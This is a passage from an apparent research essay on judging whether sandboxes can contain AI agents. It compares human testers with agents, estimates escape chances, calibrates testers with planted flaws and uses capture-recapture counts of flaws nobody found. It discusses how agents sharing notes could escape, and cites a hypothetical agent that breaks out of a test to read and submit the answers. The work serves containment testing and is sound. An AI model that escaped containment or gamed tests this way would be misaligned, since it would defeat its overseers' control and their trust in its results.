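|---|---|---|
| Working time | Pessimistic: the tester has 120 hours, the agent one | Optimistic: the runs have 1,000 hours and can build on one another's work |
| Speed | No separate effect, because nobody is due to respond | Optimistic: agents may get out before staff act |
| Copies | Matched: one attempt each | Optimistic: one attempt against 1,000 |
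| Memory | Pessimistic: only the tester remembers earlier days | Optimistic: many agents pool their notes, the tester works alone |
| Information | Pessimistic: only the tester has the documents | Pessimistic, but less so as agents share what they learn |
| Tools | Pessimistic: only the tester can attack through a package service | Optimistic: agents can pass one another tools that work |
| Rules | Little effect: the agent can't reach any outsiders | Optimistic: an agent may attack outside systems that the tester must leave alone |
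| Willingness | Pessimistic: only the tester is sure to try | Pessimistic, but one willing agent may recruit others |

Working time, memory and tools favour different sides in different columns, although the tester did exactly the same work. In the isolated run, speed is the only affordance that clearly favours the agent, since it lets the agent do more in its hour. Even if the agent did 20 hours of expert work in that time, the tester would have worked six times that long. The dominance rule nearly applies, so the tester's failure is evidence that containment holds.

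How strongly it does so depends on how likely the tester was to find a route that the AI would find. Let *r* be the owners' estimate, before the exercise, of the chance that such a route exists, and *d* the chance that the tester would have found it. After the tester fails, the chance that the route exists is

*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*].

If the isolated agent would find a route in 1 per cent of its runs, and documents again triple the tester's hourly chance, the tester has a 97 per cent chance of finding it within 120 hours. If the tester does not find it, owners who began with *r* = 20 per cent would put the chance that it exists at about 0.6 per cent. People can overlook things however long they look, as the professionals did with the old server in the study by Lin and colleagues. Allowing a one-in-ten chance of such a blind spot raises the answer to 3 per cent, which is still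 far below 20.

For the thousand runs with a shared service, the owners also have to consider routes like the one with three facts. If such a route exists, the agents have an 86 per cent chance of finding it, while the informed tester has only a 29 per cent chance. If the owners again start with a 20 per cent chance that the route exists, the tester's failure lowers it to 15 per cent, so they learn very little. They should probably also start from a higher figure, because agents that pool their notes can use routes that no single run could.

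These numbers are based on the assumption that the agent is no better per hour than an uninformed tester. This may be false for a strong model, even in the isolated case. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

Owners can also change the deployment to match the exercise. If each of the thousand runs had a private copy of the package service, the chance of collecting all three facts would fall from 86 per cent to 1 in 37,000. Removing the service may be impractical, since agents often need to install software. Green notes that OpenAI allowed its agents no network route other than its package service.

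Isolation wouldn't help against an escape that needs only one fact. If each run had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand isolated runs would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 30 per cent for the informed tester.

### Calibrating testers with planted flaws

The value of *d* was a guess in both deployments. To estimate it, organisers can plant known flaws in copies of the sandbox and see which ones the testers and the model each find. The testers should work under the conditions of the exercise, and the model under those of the deployment. If the deployment will have a thousand runs with shared notes, the calibration should too.

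Suppose the organisers plant 20 flaws, the model finds 10, and the testers find 8 of those 10. The organisers would then estimate *d* at 80 per cent. Flaws that only the testers find don't count towards this estimate. Because the sample is only ten flaws, the 95 per cent interval for *d* runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the testers worked as a group, the estimate applies only to a group of that size, and a single tester would probably do worse.

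The calibration would also provide measured human times, which the container-escape benchmark lacks. Three experts rated the difficulty of its 18 tasks on a five-point scale. Their ratings for a task never differed by more than two points, but each pair of experts gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 tasks.

People can plant only the kinds of flaws they know about. Marchand and colleagues restricted their benchmark to documented weaknesses because a fixed set gives a controlled measure of skill. Testers and models may both find such flaws easily, for instance by recalling a published report, but differ greatly in how well they find new kinds. An estimate of *d* from planted flaws may therefore be too high for the flaws that worry the owners most.

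Players may also escape by a route that nobody planted. Two of the four unintended escapes in the benchmark used default login details in the virtual machine around the container. If a player takes such an easy exit during a calibration, organisers may not learn whether the player would have found the planted flaw. They can close the exit and repeat the attempt, but they should first record the escape as a real finding.

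*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a more serious version of this problem. In its hypothetical example, an agent that should be looking for flaws breaks out of the test environment, reads the answers and submits them all without analysing anything. The paper concludes that a test environment must be more secure than its target. That is difficult when the target is the sandbox itself. Organisers should at least keep the list of planted flaws on a machine with no connection to the test.

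Calibrations also go out of date. One made with Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025 would have lasted less than five months, until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The testers' results would still be valid, so the organisers would only have to run the new model on the same planted flaws, provided those flaws had not become public.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The organisers know how many planted flaws there are to find. They have to estimate the number of accidental flaws from the overlap between two players' findings, as in the earlier example of a model and a tester with three flaws in common. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and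 colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after reviewers have inspected it.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the formula for two inspectors. Let *N* be the unknown total. If one inspector finds each flaw with chance *p*₁ and the other with chance *p*₂, they can expect to find *n*₁ = *Np*₁ and *n*₂ = *Np*₂ flaws. If they work independently, the expected number that both find is *m* = *Np*₁*p*₂. Multiplying *n*₁ by *n*₂ and dividing by *m* cancels both chances and leaves

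*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose human testers find 12 accidental flaws in a sandbox, the model finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 flaws. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

Such small numbers make the estimate rough. With one more flaw in common it would be 24, and with one fewer it would be 40. The result can therefore depend on whether the organisers count two similar findings as the same flaw. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, a medical study that counts infections from two registers, uses an adjusted formula:

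(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Here it gives about 28 flaws, with the usual 95 per cent interval running from the 18 already found to about 41. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such intervals to single figures because the intervals convey more information.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

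The interval allows for chance but not for flaws that are hard for both the testers and the model to find. If the sandbox contained another 20 flaws that neither could see, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50.

The same thing happens, less starkly, when some flaws are merely harder to find than others. Suppose the sandbox has 16 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. The testers and the model each find half of the easy flaws, while the testers find a tenth of the hard ones and the model a twentieth. On average the testers find 8 + 4 = 12, the model finds 8 + 2 = 10, and they have about 4 in common. These counts gave an estimate of 30 flaws, but the sandbox has 56, and about 38 of them remain unfound.

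Medical statisticians call this positive dependence between lists. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* attributes it partly to differences in how likely each case is to appear on any list. Software inspections have the same problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, says that the estimates come out too low because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

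AI assistants increase the overlap further. Early in 2026, the Linux developer Willy Tarreau said in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the kernel's security list had begun to receive duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which had never happened before. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* attributes such duplicates to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. If the testers in the example had used the model as an assistant and the overlap had risen from 4 to 8, the estimated total would be 15 flaws. They would have found 14 different flaws, so only one would seem to remain. Testers whose findings go into the estimate should therefore work without the model under test.

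Differing blind spots, like those of ARTEMIS and the professionals, instead reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Shared blind spots seem the more likely problem in a small sandbox where everyone uses the same harness, but two lists alone aren't enough to tell which effect is larger. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of medical studies, recommends at least three sources for this reason.

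Research on software inspection supports using more than two lists. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models substantially underestimated the number of defects. Organisers should keep a separate list for each human tester and each distinct AI model, instead of combining all the people into one. Many runs of the same AI model shouldn't count as separate inspectors, since they tend to miss the same things.

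With several lists, organisers can use capture-recapture methods that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. They can also fit a curve to the number of people who found each flaw and extend it to estimate how many flaws nobody found. Briand and colleagues tested both approaches on inspections of satellite software documents by professionals at a NASA centre, where later development had shown which defects the documents contained. Capture-recapture estimates were sometimes far too high or too low. A rule for choosing between the two approaches was about as accurate on the same data and avoided these extremes.

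Planted flaws offer a check on the estimate, because their true number is known. Suppose the organisers plant 30, the testers find 15, the model finds 12, and 9 are on both lists. The formula gives 20, which is a third too low. It is still safer to treat the estimate of 30 accidental flaws as a probable minimum than to multiply it by 1.5 and report 45. In a later study, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tried to correct estimates using the errors from earlier inspections. They identified theoretical limits to this approach, and their data confirmed them.

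The overlap may be more useful than the total for judging a human exercise. The testers found only 4 of the 10 accidental flaws the model found. If those 10 are typical of what the model can find, *d* is about 40 per cent, and a clean result from the same testers would be weak evidence even if the estimate of 12 remaining flaws were exactly right.

### What organisers should report

Readers can make these corrections only if they know how the exercise worked. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what organisers should disclose. Only three of the six exercises they studied in detail had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour found. Organisers usually disclosed what the testing cost when they used crowdworkers, but not when they used experts. The survey's questions for organisers cover the time, computing power, money and expertise an exercise used,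 but an exercise with a stand-in tester needs more specific questions.

| Item | What to state | What readers can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Active hours as well as dates | How the effort compares with the agent's working time |
| Sessions | Their number and length, and when the tester learned each important fact | Whether an agent without memory could have made the same escape |
| Notes | What the tester could keep or share between sessions | How the tester's memory compares with the agent's |
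| Information | Which documents the tester received, and when | Which findings depend on facts a model may lack |
| Tools | The harness, other software, colleagues and AI assistants | Which routes the interface opened or hid, and whether testers and model worked independently |
| Rules | What the organisers prohibited, and which leads the tester dropped as a result | Which routes remain untested |
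| Number of testers | How many took part and whether they worked separately | How many independent attempts the sandbox withstood |
| Help given | Each leg-up and the barrier it let the tester skip | Which parts of an escape the tester achieved unaided |
| Deployment | The model, number of runs, token budget, shared services, and who responds to alerts and how fast | Whether the result applies to the system in use |

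The organisers should also say whether the tester ran out of time, gave up or was still making progress when the test ended. If monitoring is part of the containment, they should report the time and step of each alert.

Without a description of the deployment, readers can't tell whether the rest of the list describes a generous test or an inadequate one. If a company tests a sandbox meant for single isolated runs and later connects it to a shared package service, anyone with the description can see that the old result no longer covers the deployment. A company can publish everything in the table in general terms without revealing how a tester escaped.
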